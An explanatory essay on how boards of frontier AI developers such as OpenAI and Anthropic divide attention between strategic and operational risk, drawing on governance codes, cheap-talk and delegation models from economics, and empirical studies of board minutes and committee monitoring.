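# How the boards of frontier AI developers divide their attention between strategic and operational risk

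## What a board decides, and the two kinds of risk it oversees

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest financial commitments, and oversees the risks the company takes. A few directors may also be executives. The others, known as outside directors, hold no management post and usually have a career elsewhere.

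Boards of this kind oversee the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet. These companies decide how fast to advance a model's capabilities, whether to release it, and how much to risk to stay ahead of rivals, and their decisions affect many people besides their shareholders. People disagree about whether the boards can judge such decisions or whether directors mostly process reports about incidents and individual models.

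### A part-time job with wide powers

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, a board either manages the company's business itself or directs others who do. Boards of large companies nearly always direct others. The law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board may lawfully base its decisions on papers that management wrote.

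The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015) gives a fuller description of the board's job. It is a non-binding standard, mainly for listed companies, that the organisation's member countries revised in 2023. It recommends that the board review and guide strategy, oversee major capital spending and acquisitions, and select top executives and replace them when necessary. The board should also oversee risk management, which includes specifying the types and amount of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals.

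The chief executive usually proposes a company's strategy, the board agrees it, and the chief executive then delivers it, according to the *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) from Britain's governance regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The chief executive must also make sure that management gives directors accurate and timely information. The board therefore judges the chief executive's proposal using information for which the chief executive is responsible. The OECD notes that outside directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers, a gap economists call an information asymmetry.

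Directors' limited time widens this gap. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) cites a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, in which independent directors' yearly commitment rose over a decade from under 250 hours to more than 300, or between seven and eight working weeks. The search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found averages of 242 hours for directors of public companies and 148 for directors of private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic did most of their growing as private companies, but neither survey is about AI developers, and their directors may well put in more time.

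Much of that time goes on reading. Pantelides's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* reports that the papers for one board meeting average 294 pages at companies with revenue above $600 million. She estimates that directors read up to 30 pages an hour and spend three to four hours on each set, enough for 120 pages at most. At companies with revenue above $100 million, the average meeting covers 11 items in 3 hours and 48 minutes, or about 21 minutes an item. Her employer, Board Intelligence, sells tools for preparing board papers and took the figures from its own clients and surveys, so it has a commercial interest in finding the papers too long. Even allowing for that, such meetings probably leave little time for a long discussion of the company's future.

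### Strategic and operational risk

Strategic risk comes from a deliberate choice of direction, such as racing for a capability, releasing a model or committing to a level of spending. Operational risk is the risk of failures in carrying out that direction, such as a security breach, a skipped review or a faulty safeguard.

Strategic and operational risk correspond closely to two of the three categories that Kaplan and Mikes (2012) proposed in *Managing Risks*. "Preventable" risks arise inside the company and bring it no strategic benefit, such as an employee bribing an official or a routine process breaking down. The company should try to eliminate them, within reason, through rules, internal controls and audits. "Strategy" risks are ones a company accepts voluntarily in the hope of a higher return, as a bank does whenever it lends, so eliminating them would mean giving up the business.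 "External" risks come from events the company cannot prevent, such as earthquakes or changes of government, so its managers can only try to foresee them and reduce the damage.

Each category calls for a different kind of attention, and this difference is the part of the scheme that matters most for boards. A checklist can establish whether staff completed a security review, but not whether the company should be in the business at all, and Kaplan and Mikes argue that rules discourage people from raising that doubt. For strategy risks they recommend open argument, backed by someone with the standing to challenge the people in charge. Their best example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft for NASA. A review board of independent technical experts challenges each project's design and sets the money and time it must hold in reserve. The reserve is 10% to 20% for a simple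 extension of an earlier mission, and perhaps 50% to 75% for a component that has never worked on Earth. JPL has deferred or cancelled projects that could not fund their reserves.

Frontier AI fits the three categories less neatly than spacecraft do. Kaplan and Mikes count a competitor's radical move as an external risk, but a developer that releases a powerful model may provoke that move, and would then have at least partly chosen the risk. Kaplan and Mikes do allow some risks to move between categories. For example, the Indian software company Infosys treated foreign visa restrictions, which it could not control, as a risk to its own strategy, and began tracking how many of its employees already held work permits or second citizenships abroad.

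Bank regulators also differ on where to draw the boundary. In the *Operational risk* (2026) chapter of its guidelines, the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from external events, and expressly excludes strategic risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, includes poor implementation of a decision under strategic risk in *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019). A sound plan that staff carried out badly would therefore be a strategic matter for the OCC but an operational one under the definitions given above. The OCC adds that its categories are "not mutually exclusive" and that one product can expose a bank to several kinds of risk at once.

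### One release, two kinds of question

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and management wants to release it in three weeks. The directors read in a safety report that the model stayed below the company's danger limits on 38 of 40 tests, and that engineers have added safeguards for the other two. Hired attackers got past those safeguards in 3 of 500 attempts. The company has had one breach since the last meeting, in which an outsider used a contractor's account to read internal code until the security team cut off access a day later. Six fixes remain open, including a serious one that the engineers expect to finish before launch.

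Figures like these are incident metrics, which are counts or ratings of things that went wrong or that staff tested. Management periodically reports them to the board. A conscientious director can use them to ask who set the danger limits or what the three successful attackers extracted, and to insist that the launch wait for the serious fix.

She will not learn from them whether the release would lead rivals to launch their own models sooner and with less testing. They also won't tell her how many customers and how much revenue the company would lose by waiting three months, or what it could find out about the model in that time. The report doesn't cover whether to train the successor either, though the company may already have ordered the chips for it. Better testing would not answer these questions, because they concern what might happen if everything worked as planned. With no incidents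 or a page of minor ones, the report would still not show whether the company was making a reckless bet or a sound one.

This pattern is common outside AI. COSO, a private body that American accounting and auditing associations sponsor, observes in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) that organisations often assess risk only against a strategy they have already chosen, asking what could derail the plan. In COSO's professional opinion, two other matters can have far more effect: whether the strategy fits the organisation's mission, and what follows from choosing it over the alternatives. The question of mission matters especially at OpenAI and Anthropic because each is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct.

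The board can't fully separate the safety report from the strategic questions. Whether the model stayed below the danger limits in the example is an operational fact, but setting those limits was a strategic choice about how much danger the company would accept in return for a launch. Similarly, an engineer can treat the attackers' 3 successes in 500 as a defect to repair, but a director who votes to release the model anyway is betting that the remaining failures will be tolerable. Strategic decisions can also create operational risk, as when a company shortens its schedule to beat a rival to market and people skip reviews to meet it.

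The 2010 explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico involved both strategic and operational risk. Kaplan and Mikes cite the high risks BP accepted in drilling miles below the surface for valuable oil as an example of strategy risk. BP's incoming chief executive had promised in 2007 to put safety first, and his new rules required employees to use lids on their coffee cups while walking. An American commission of inquiry attributed the disaster to management failures that left people unable to identify, evaluate and communicate the risks they faced.

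### Three answers in dispute

Those who think boards can judge the bets point out that there are few of them. A director need not understand how a model works to ask what the company would do if a rival released first, just as a bank's directors can set a lending policy without assessing every loan. Boards can also bring in outside experts, and they choose the person who will carry out the strategy. Some developers have added their own oversight bodies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee that can review management's decisions, though the power to reverse them lies with the board itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has financially disinterested trustees who elect a majority of the board. JPL's experience suggests that determined outsiders can restrain very able engineers, but it is an imperfect precedent. The outsiders there are themselves engineers,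 and Kaplan and Mikes think the method suits JPL because its risks change slowly. A developer that replaces its best model every few months looks more like an investment bank, where a single deal can transform the risks. For such firms, Kaplan and Mikes recommend placing experts beside the people who make the deals, though they warn that these experts tend to "go native".

Sceptics reply that boards mostly process reports, whatever they could do. COSO's observation supports this view, and many directors agree. In Board Intelligence's surveys, the share of directors who thought their board was too absorbed in detail rose from 71% in 2022 to 80% in 2024, although people who answer a questionnaire about board problems may be unusually aware of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which are published policies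 on which capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each level requires. On board-level oversight, the review gave OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine companies 10% or less. It concluded that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These findings are good evidence that few of the policies give the board a defined part in that decision, but weaker evidence about what directors discuss, since a board could debate the pace of development at length without any safety framework mentioning it.

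On another view, the distinction between strategic and operational risk fails because a board's strategy is the sum of its individual decisions. A board approves a release in spring, a budget in summer and another release in autumn, but never votes separately on whether to join a race. If so, a director who reads the test results closely and votes on a release is already judging the strategic risk, and has no other occasion to judge it. The complaint that boards spend too long on individual models would then be misplaced.

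This third view describes the release decision well, but it doesn't account well for commitments made before any release. A company orders chips and starts training a successor long before the board has test results to read. A series of separate approvals can also lead a board to a position it would never have approved in one step. Kaplan and Mikes describe two habits that produce this result: putting more resources into a course of action that is already failing, and tolerating small defects until early warnings look like false alarms. So even if the bets do arrive one release at a time, it is unclear whether anyone on the board is tracking their combined effect.

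### Four questions to ask of each case

The minutes of these boards almost never become public, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the dispute. Sworn testimony, company policies and the dates of announcements sometimes provide evidence on four narrower questions.

Whether the board knew about a decision beforehand depends on when the company became committed, which may be well before the public launch. If management has already promised the model to customers, directors who hear about it a week before launch are too late to do much. The FRC suggests bringing executives in early, so that directors can challenge assumptions well before the decision. It lists a tendency to bring matters to the board "for sign-off rather than debate" among the causes of poor decisions.

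A board that receives only one proposal, with a list of precautions attached, can approve or reject it but has nothing to compare it with. In the invented example, management could release the model to everyone, offer it to a few hundred vetted customers, hold it back for three months, or keep it for internal use. Each option has its own risks.

One test of a board's oversight is whether it had information that management did not control. The OECD recommends that outside directors have access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and to independent advice at the company's expense. For significant decisions, the FRC suggests commissioning an independent report or appointing a devil's advocate. Kaplan and Mikes found that risk managers at the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had had little access to their boards. How independent the information is depends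 on who chose the adviser, who set the scope of the work and who could edit the findings before the directors saw them.

A board may have the right to refuse a proposal but be unable to make the refusal hold. The right to decide is formal authority, whereas real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the information or with people the company cannot do without. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the directors may never have resisted, or management may have known what they would reject and not proposed it.

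## Economic theory: why executives may tell a board less than it needs

Economists have built several models of what happens when one party has the information and another has the right to decide. These models show when a chief executive would have reason to be vague without lying, and when a board could expect a full answer. They are not evidence of what executives at any AI developer have told their directors.

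### A chief executive who wants to go a little faster

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message doesn't itself change either party's payoff, and nobody can check whether it is true, which game theorists call cheap talk.

Suppose the best pace for deploying new models lies somewhere between 0, the slowest, and 1, the fastest. The chief executive knows the best pace, but the directors initially consider every value equally likely. They want the company to move at the best pace, while she wants it to move faster by an amount b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the pace it wants.

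The executive won't be fully honest even when b is small. Suppose b is 0.05 and the best pace is 0.50. If the directors believed her figure, she would report 0.55. If they learned to subtract 0.05, she would report 0.60. No exact figure is credible, but a range can be. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range.

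The widths of the ranges follow from one condition, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, derives. On hearing a range, the directors choose its midpoint. When the best pace falls exactly on the border between two ranges, the chief executive must be indifferent between reporting the lower one and the upper one. The pace she wants, which is b above the border, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. That happens only if the upper range is wider than the lower one by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, they fill the whole scale when

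Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w has to be positive, N different messages can survive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side of that inequality is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the chief executive can credibly send at most three different messages. The cut-offs fall near 0.13 and 0.47, and she can in effect say "slow", "medium" or "fast". With b = 0.2, she can send only two, and the cut-off is 0.1. She can credibly call for caution in the slowest tenth of cases, and she sends the same message in all the others. With b = 0.25, she can send no informative message, and the directors choose 0.5 whatever she tells them.

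The chief executive's message is vaguest when she urges speed. With b = 0.05, "slow" covers 13% of the scale and "fast" covers 53%. Directors can believe a call for caution because it goes against her own leaning, but she would be tempted to recommend speed whether or not the facts supported it. A board therefore learns much more from a request to slow down than from a claim that the company must hurry, even when that claim is right.

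These figures are also a best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the directors ignore everything they hear. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages in the laboratory became less informative as players' preferences diverged, but the equilibrium that is best for both sides did not explain the results. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exact cut-offs.

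### Why countable matters travel upward more easily

Many incident metrics can be checked against test logs or security records, so they are not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older line of research in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Withholding information tends to fail under those conditions. If a safety report leaves out how often hired attackers got past a model's safeguards, the directors will suspect that the number is bad. An executive with a reasonably good number would rather show it than attract that suspicion, so directors soon take silence to mean a mediocre number or worse. Executives with mediocre numbers then have a reason to show theirs too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst result is worth hiding.

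The unraveling argument doesn't apply to claims about a race, because executives can't prove them. No record can show that a rival will release its model in spring if the company waits until summer, or that three more months of study would uncover a dangerous flaw. Even afterwards, directors see only the results of the course the company took. "We have to release now" is therefore cheap talk, and directors have to discount it. Counts also pass through several layers of management with little change, while each manager who relays a judgment can add their own bias. Boards may therefore receive detailed reports on what can be counted but only broad recommendations on the company's direction, even if nobody intends to conceal anything.

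Unravelling works only if the directors know the figure exists. If they can't tell whether staff ran a test, an executive with a bad result can pass for one who has no result. She may also prefer not to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a sender who must spend resources to acquire information. She reports everything she knows, but chooses not to learn what she would have withheld. At an AI developer, that might mean skipping an expensive test, or never commissioning a study of what a six-month delay would cost. The board would then receive an honest but incomplete report, and if directors asked whether management was withholding anything, management would truthfully say no.

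A fixed list of compulsory tests closes much of this gap for incident metrics, because the board can then see when an entry is blank. Such a list is harder to write for judgments about a race.

### Tougher oversight and less candour

A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines how the two roles conflict. A chief executive who shares what she knows gets better advice, but the directors can also use that information to monitor her more closely. An independent board monitors harder, so she may tell it less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be best.

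This trade-off matters most for information that the chief executive can keep to herself. Company rules may require her to report a breach however strict the directors are, but no rule requires her to mention a private doubt about whether the company should be training a larger model. If she raises the doubt, she may get useful advice, but the directors may also remember it when she later asks for money to train the model. A strict board could therefore receive excellent incident reports and still hear about major decisions late.

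One remedy is for the board to promise not to evaluate managers' performance using what they tell it. A draft of *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) attributes this idea to an earlier version of Adams and Ferreira's work, which also considered the separate monitoring and advisory boards common in Europe. The promise would be hard to keep at a frontier AI developer. If a chief executive admits that a project she championed looks reckless, the directors can hardly ignore that when they next consider whether she should run the company.

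### Keeping the decision or handing it over

If so little credible information reaches the directors, they may not be the right people to make the decision. The published version of Harris and Raviv's paper (2008) shows that shareholders sometimes do better when insiders control the board. In the model, the board sets the "scale" of the firm, which can stand for any strategic decision. Executives know one fact relevant to that decision, but they want a larger scale than is best for profits. Outside directors can learn a different relevant fact, but only with effort.

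According to Harris and Raviv's draft, insiders should have control when their information matters far more than the outside directors' does, and the outside directors should have it when the two sides' information is about equally important. Directors who have learned nothing for themselves should hand over the decision as long as b is smaller than the standard deviation of what the executives know, a measure of the directors' uncertainty. That threshold is about 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 1 used above. At b = 0.25, the directors cannot believe anything the chief executive says about the best pace, yet they do better to let her choose it, because she will overshoot by 0.25 every time and they would typically miss by 0.29.

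When directors with no information of their own delegate a decision, they do best to set an upper limit that sometimes binds. In the numerical example, the best limit is 1 − b. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the pace the company adopts and the best pace.

| Chief executive's leaning (b) | Board decides after hearing her | She decides freely | She decides, up to a limit of 1 − b |
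|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Directors can set the limit with only a rough idea of how far the chief executive's wishes differ from theirs, and part-time directors may well have one. A safety framework that bars release above a stated level of danger works partly in this way. The framework also gives incident metrics a strategic use, since test results can show when the company has reached the limit.

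The case for delegation is weaker at a frontier AI developer than in this model, where going too slowly is as bad as going too fast. If going too fast could do irreversible harm, directors should accept many needless delays to prevent one disaster. Harris and Raviv also assume that outside directors perfectly represent the shareholders. The directors of a PBC must also consider other people, and the best pace for everyone may be further from the chief executive's preferred pace than the most profitable pace is.

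Deimen and Szalay (2017) raise a different objection, that experts choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision himself learns what serves his own purposes. If he has to advise someone else, he may under some conditions gather information that is equally useful to both, and that person then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it. The point applies well to AI developers, whose managers decide which tests to run and which questions to study. A board that delegates a decision may also lose the research it would have needed to make it.

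Outside directors could depend less on executives by becoming better informed, but Harris and Raviv identify a free-rider problem. A director who studies a question spends their own time and effort, while all the directors share the benefit. Each director therefore does less of this work as the board grows.

A veto may be useful even to an uninformed board. Harris and Raviv cite experiments by Gillette and colleagues in which informed insiders wanted every project to go ahead and uninformed outsiders could block projects. The average project lost money, and in the great majority of cases the good projects went through and the bad ones did not. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project had been profitable, the outsiders would have approved everything, making their veto worthless. A new frontier model probably looks like a good project to most directors. If Harris and Raviv are right,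 a veto would restrain management only where the directors began with a presumption against release.

### Approval without control

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). A director who has only formal authority will often approve a proposal because blocking it without enough information seems worse. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, so a board that took some of it back might see fewer good ideas.

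"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" lists conditions that increase subordinates' real authority: overload, urgent decisions, lenient rules, reputation, performance measurement and having more than one superior. Many of these could apply at a frontier AI developer. Its directors may be unable to finish reading their board papers, a rival's launch can make a decision urgent, and a chief executive with a record of successful bets is hard to contradict.

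Performance measurement is a less obvious item on the list, since measuring people usually seems like a way to control them. In a board's case, good figures plausibly give directors less reason to look further. A run of clean incident reports might then strengthen the chief executive's control over strategic choices that the reports don't measure.

A board can be told too little even when no one has a hidden motive. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) is concerned less with conflicting interests than with attention. Ocasio argues that what a firm does depends on what its decision-makers pay attention to, which depends in turn on their situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships channel issues into particular communications and procedures. A security breach might have a reporting form, a deadline, a manager responsible for it and a regular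 place on a committee's agenda. Whether the company should leave a race may have none of these, so it comes up only when someone makes a point of raising it.

Directors probably need agenda time to judge strategic risk, but time alone doesn't give them the information they need. If they reserved an hour at every meeting to discuss the pace of development, they would still spend it listening to a chief executive who wants to go faster, and Crawford and Sobel's limits on what she can credibly tell them would still apply.

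Later work in this tradition defines strategy as the pattern of an organisation's attention, according to *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Joseph et al., 2024). *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2005) describes strategy as forming across many operational and governance channels, some tightly linked and others loosely. This partly supports the view that a board's strategy is the sum of its separate decisions. It also suggests that part of the strategy forms outside the boardroom, as product teams, computing contracts and release dates each push the company a little further into a race.

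### How well the assumptions fit

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the chief executive speaks to her board only once, but a real one reports every few weeks and has a reputation to protect. That should make her more careful about claims the board can soon check. If she says that engineers will fix a flaw before launch, the directors will know within weeks whether she was right, but if she says that waiting would let a rival take the market, and the company doesn't wait, they may never find out. Repeated reporting therefore probably improves operational reports more than strategic ones.

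Directors can also ask more than one person. Wolitzky describes a simple scheme for a decision-maker with two advisers who both know the truth. The decision-maker questions each adviser and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike, so neither can gain by misreporting alone. A board might question the chief executive and the head of safety separately, and postpone the launch for a year if they disagreed. Wolitzky notes that the assumptions are not necessarily realistic. The threat is the difficult part for a board, because a year's delay could hurt the company as much as its executives. The head of safety may also owe her job to the chief executive.

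Leaks to the press or to individual directors give the board an unplanned source of information besides its executives, while audits and embedded evaluators do so by design. An executive who expects a breach to become public has good reason to tell the board first. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that outside information leads senders to reveal more in some settings and less in others, and that better outside information can leave the receiver worse off.

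Comparisons offer another way around the problem. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so he has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. Similarly, a chief executive determined to release something could credibly tell the board which of two models is safer, if she favours neither. She could not credibly compare releasing a model now with releasing it in three months, because she already leans one way on that choice.

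Directors and executives who share a mission should have a smaller b. At b = 0.01, an executive can credibly send seven different messages instead of three. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stated public purpose, which may lower b. But b measures disagreement about what to do given the same facts, and people with identical goals can disagree about that. Two people who both want advanced AI to benefit everyone may still differ over whether the company should stay ahead of its competitors or hold back.

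Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender knows the truth. A chief executive can look up last month's breaches, but nobody knows how rivals will respond to a launch, and she may be sincerely wrong about it. Directors who share her outlook would then hear her mistaken view in full and have little reason to question it.

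## Studies of ordinary boards: what directors know and how they spend their time

The economic models predict what a chief executive would tell her board. They are hard to test on real boards because companies seldom let researchers read even the minutes. Most studies instead infer what directors know and do from public facts, such as who sits on which committee and how investors react to the company's decisions. One Israeli study, based on full minutes, is a rare exception.

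### What reaches the agenda

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyses the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011, a working-paper version). The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, over one year per company between 2007 and 2009, and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv sorted the 4,758 pages by hand into 2,459 items, each either an update to the board or a decision by it.

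About two-thirds of the items were supervisory, such as audits, financial reports, purchasing contracts and staff benefits. The rest were managerial, such as budgets, business projects and the hiring and firing of executives. Supervisory matters made up 60% of the items at full board meetings and 79% in committees. Only 15 of the 2,459 items concerned strategy itself, little more than one per company in the year.

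These figures count items, not time. Directors approved the minutes of earlier meetings 191 times. Each approval counts as supervision and presumably took seconds, while a single strategy item could have filled an afternoon. Leaving out those approvals lowers the supervisory share of all items only from 69% to 66%. A bigger problem is that strategy can come up under other labels. The minutes contain 174 items on business projects, 118 on investment and finance, and 106 on budgets, and some of these must have affected the company's direction. So the boards seldom held a structured discussion of that direction, but they often dealt with parts of it. This fits the view that a board's strategy is the sum of its separate decisions.

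The directors heard about many of those parts through updates that called for no decision. Such updates made up two-thirds of the items on business issues, compared with 42% of all items. (The working paper swaps its totals for updates and decisions in places, but its counts by topic support the 42%.) At one company that had lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive regularly told the board about his talks with possible replacements, then chose one himself and explained his choice. The board voted only on the legal documents, two meetings later.

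### How directors respond

Management presented a single proposal in 99% of the decisions these boards made. The directors wholly or partly refused what the chief executive wanted in 2.5% of decisions. The rate was 1% for business issues, compared with 4.5% for financial matters and for personnel and benefits.

A low rate of refusal doesn't prove that directors agreed with management. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too high. One board made him reduce it. At the other, the chief executive replied that he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original figures. A count of votes would show resistance only at the first company.

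Directors could also be reluctant to choose when they had the chance. In a dispute over the assumptions behind one company's financial reports, the board refused for several months to pick between two versions and told the parties to agree on one.

The boards more often took steps short of refusal. They asked for more information on 8% of items and took initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Most of this activity concerned audits, contracts and personnel. One board spent two meetings examining which employees should receive a company car and what type, then wrote a new policy.

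When strategy did come up, boards asked for more information on 4 of the 15 items and took an initiative on 3, about twice their usual rate. Fifteen items are too few to establish much, but the agenda may have limited these directors' involvement in strategy more than a lack of interest did.

The boards were also unusually active in appointing and dismissing executives, taking an initiative on 25 of the 68 items on that subject. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. In at least two of those cases, the board had forced a departure that looked voluntary from outside. One of these chief executives was good at launching projects but poor at daily operations. He regularly reported operating figures to the board until they became so bad that he stopped. According to the unravelling argument, his silence should have alerted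 the directors at once, but they took many months to agree that he was wrong for the job.

Some features of these companies probably made their boards more passive than most. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach would expect better-paid directors to be more active. But Israeli law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board, which should have made the chief executive easier to resist than a founder who is also a director. The minutes leave out anything the chief executive and directors said to each other outside the meetings.

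### The price of closer monitoring

Research on American companies covers far more boards, but less directly. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock-exchange rules gave more monitoring work to independent directors, meaning outside directors with no other significant tie to the company. Most of this work falls to three committees, which oversee the accounts, executives' pay and the nomination of directors. In a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees together held an average of 12 meetings in 2000 and 19 in 2011, according to *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

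In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) studied how this load affects the rest of a director's job. They compared companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, from 1998 to 2006. They counted a board as monitoring intensely if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three committees.

Such boards did monitor better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive after poor results, they overpaid executives less, and their companies manipulated earnings less. An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), reports that when a company's shares did worse than the market by one standard deviation, the chance that its chief executive would leave rose by 3.3 percentage points under a board of this kind and by 1.2 points under other boards. The published figures may differ.

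The same boards seem to have given worse strategic advice. The draft examined 776 acquisitions worth at least $150 million each. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares did about 1.5 percentage points worse if its board monitored intensely. Investors reacted favorably to just under half of the deals, and were almost ten percentage points less likely to do so when the buyer had such a board. In their summary of the published article, Faleye and colleagues add that companies with these boards spent less on research and development and obtained lower-quality patents.

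Companies whose boards monitored intensely were also worth less. The draft measures value by Tobin's q (roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets), which averaged 2.10 in the sample. Intense monitoring was associated with a q about 0.11 lower, or some 5% of a typical company's market value. The difference was about 0.02 at relatively simple companies and 0.12 at complex ones. The complexity score is higher for companies that spend more on research, operate in more businesses and regions, or have less of their worth in physical assets. A frontier AI developer would score high on research at least.

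Faleye and colleagues think directors give each board a roughly fixed amount of time, so an extra hour on the accounts leaves an hour less for strategy. Fear of lawsuits gives directors a reason to put monitoring first. The published study adds a second explanation, that a chief executive who doubts the board's support will prefer safe, routine projects to risky research.

That second explanation leads to a different conclusion at a frontier AI developer. The study treats lower research spending as a drawback because shareholders usually lose by it. If close monitoring made a chief executive less willing to gamble on a larger and more dangerous model, the people exposed to the danger would gain even if shareholders lost. By these measures, a board that successfully restrained a reckless company could look like a poor adviser. The acquisitions result is harder to discount this way, because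 investors thought the deals themselves were bad.

Cause and effect are also uncertain, because companies that are already struggling may need more monitoring. In the draft, Faleye and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using boards' 1998 committee arrangements to predict companies' later value, and they found much the same loss. They acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot rule out other explanations.

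They also found that having at least one director who sat on none of the three committees was associated with a rise in q of 0.086, which nearly cancelled the loss of 0.097 from intense monitoring in the same analysis. The benefit came from directors with more than a year on the board, while newcomers still waiting for committee assignments made no significant difference. A board might therefore keep its close monitoring and still protect its strategic advice by leaving one or two experienced directors off these committees to focus on strategy.

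### What outside directors know

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021), in *Death by committee?*, studied committees made up entirely of outside directors. The share of all director meetings that took place in such committees rose from a quarter in 1996 to 45% in 2010. In a summary of the article, Adams and colleagues draw on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. An executive who attends a committee as a guest, without a member's vote, can influence its decisions only through what she tells the members, so she has more reason to be selective than she would as a member.

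Adams and colleagues studied directors' purchases of their own companies' shares to infer what the directors knew, which can't be observed directly. Directors of listed companies must disclose these purchases. If investors think a director knows something good that they don't, the price should rise on the news, and if the director really does, the shares should go on to do well. At companies whose boards did more of their work in committees made up only of outside directors, investors reacted less to outside directors' purchases, and the shares those directors bought performed worse afterwards.

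In a 2016 draft of the study, which uses more than 30,000 yearly observations of companies, Adams and colleagues also examined purchases by inside directors. They found the opposite pattern for these insiders, whose purchases did better the more a company relied on such committees. The gap between what executives and outside directors knew therefore seems to have widened, even though full boards met about as often as before. If companies had simply become harder for everyone to predict, the insiders' purchases would not have done better.

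Directors' share purchases are good evidence only of what they know about things that affect the share price. An outside director could predict next year's profits accurately and have no idea whether a new product was dangerous, or vice versa.

The summary of the published article also reports worse decisions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of meetings held in these committees lowered the market's reaction to an acquisition by 0.72%. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much Tobin's q would fall if the committees' role grew as much as it did around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The estimate was 2.49% when they measured that role by the committees' meetings but only 0.45% when they used the committees' stated responsibilities, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

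Directors mostly complain about time. The 2016 draft quotes a director interviewed by Cohen and colleagues, who said that reporting requirements were "taking time away from the big issues to fulfill the small issues". The draft by Faleye and colleagues cites a 2007 survey by the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, in which 84% of directors said they were spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy, at least to some extent. These remarks date from soon after a large change in the law, when directors probably found the new duties most irritating.

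The two explanations predict different effects for a specialised safety committee such as OpenAI's SSC. If time is the problem, the committee should help, because it handles the detailed safety reports and leaves the other directors free to think about the company's direction. If information is the problem, it could do harm, because the people who know most about the models would explain them to a few directors and the rest would hear a summary. Neither study looked at committees of this kind. *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value* (2019) comes a little closer, since it examines small groups of directors with broad powers. Companies that had them were worth less, and the study concludes that the harm from poorer information and weaker control outweighed the benefits.

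### When more outsiders help

Reformers often propose adding independent directors to improve boards. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) explain that such directors are thought to be fairly dispassionate about the chief executive's proposals and so to monitor them more vigilantly. Simply comparing companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few is a poor test of this idea, because a company may add them when it is already in trouble.

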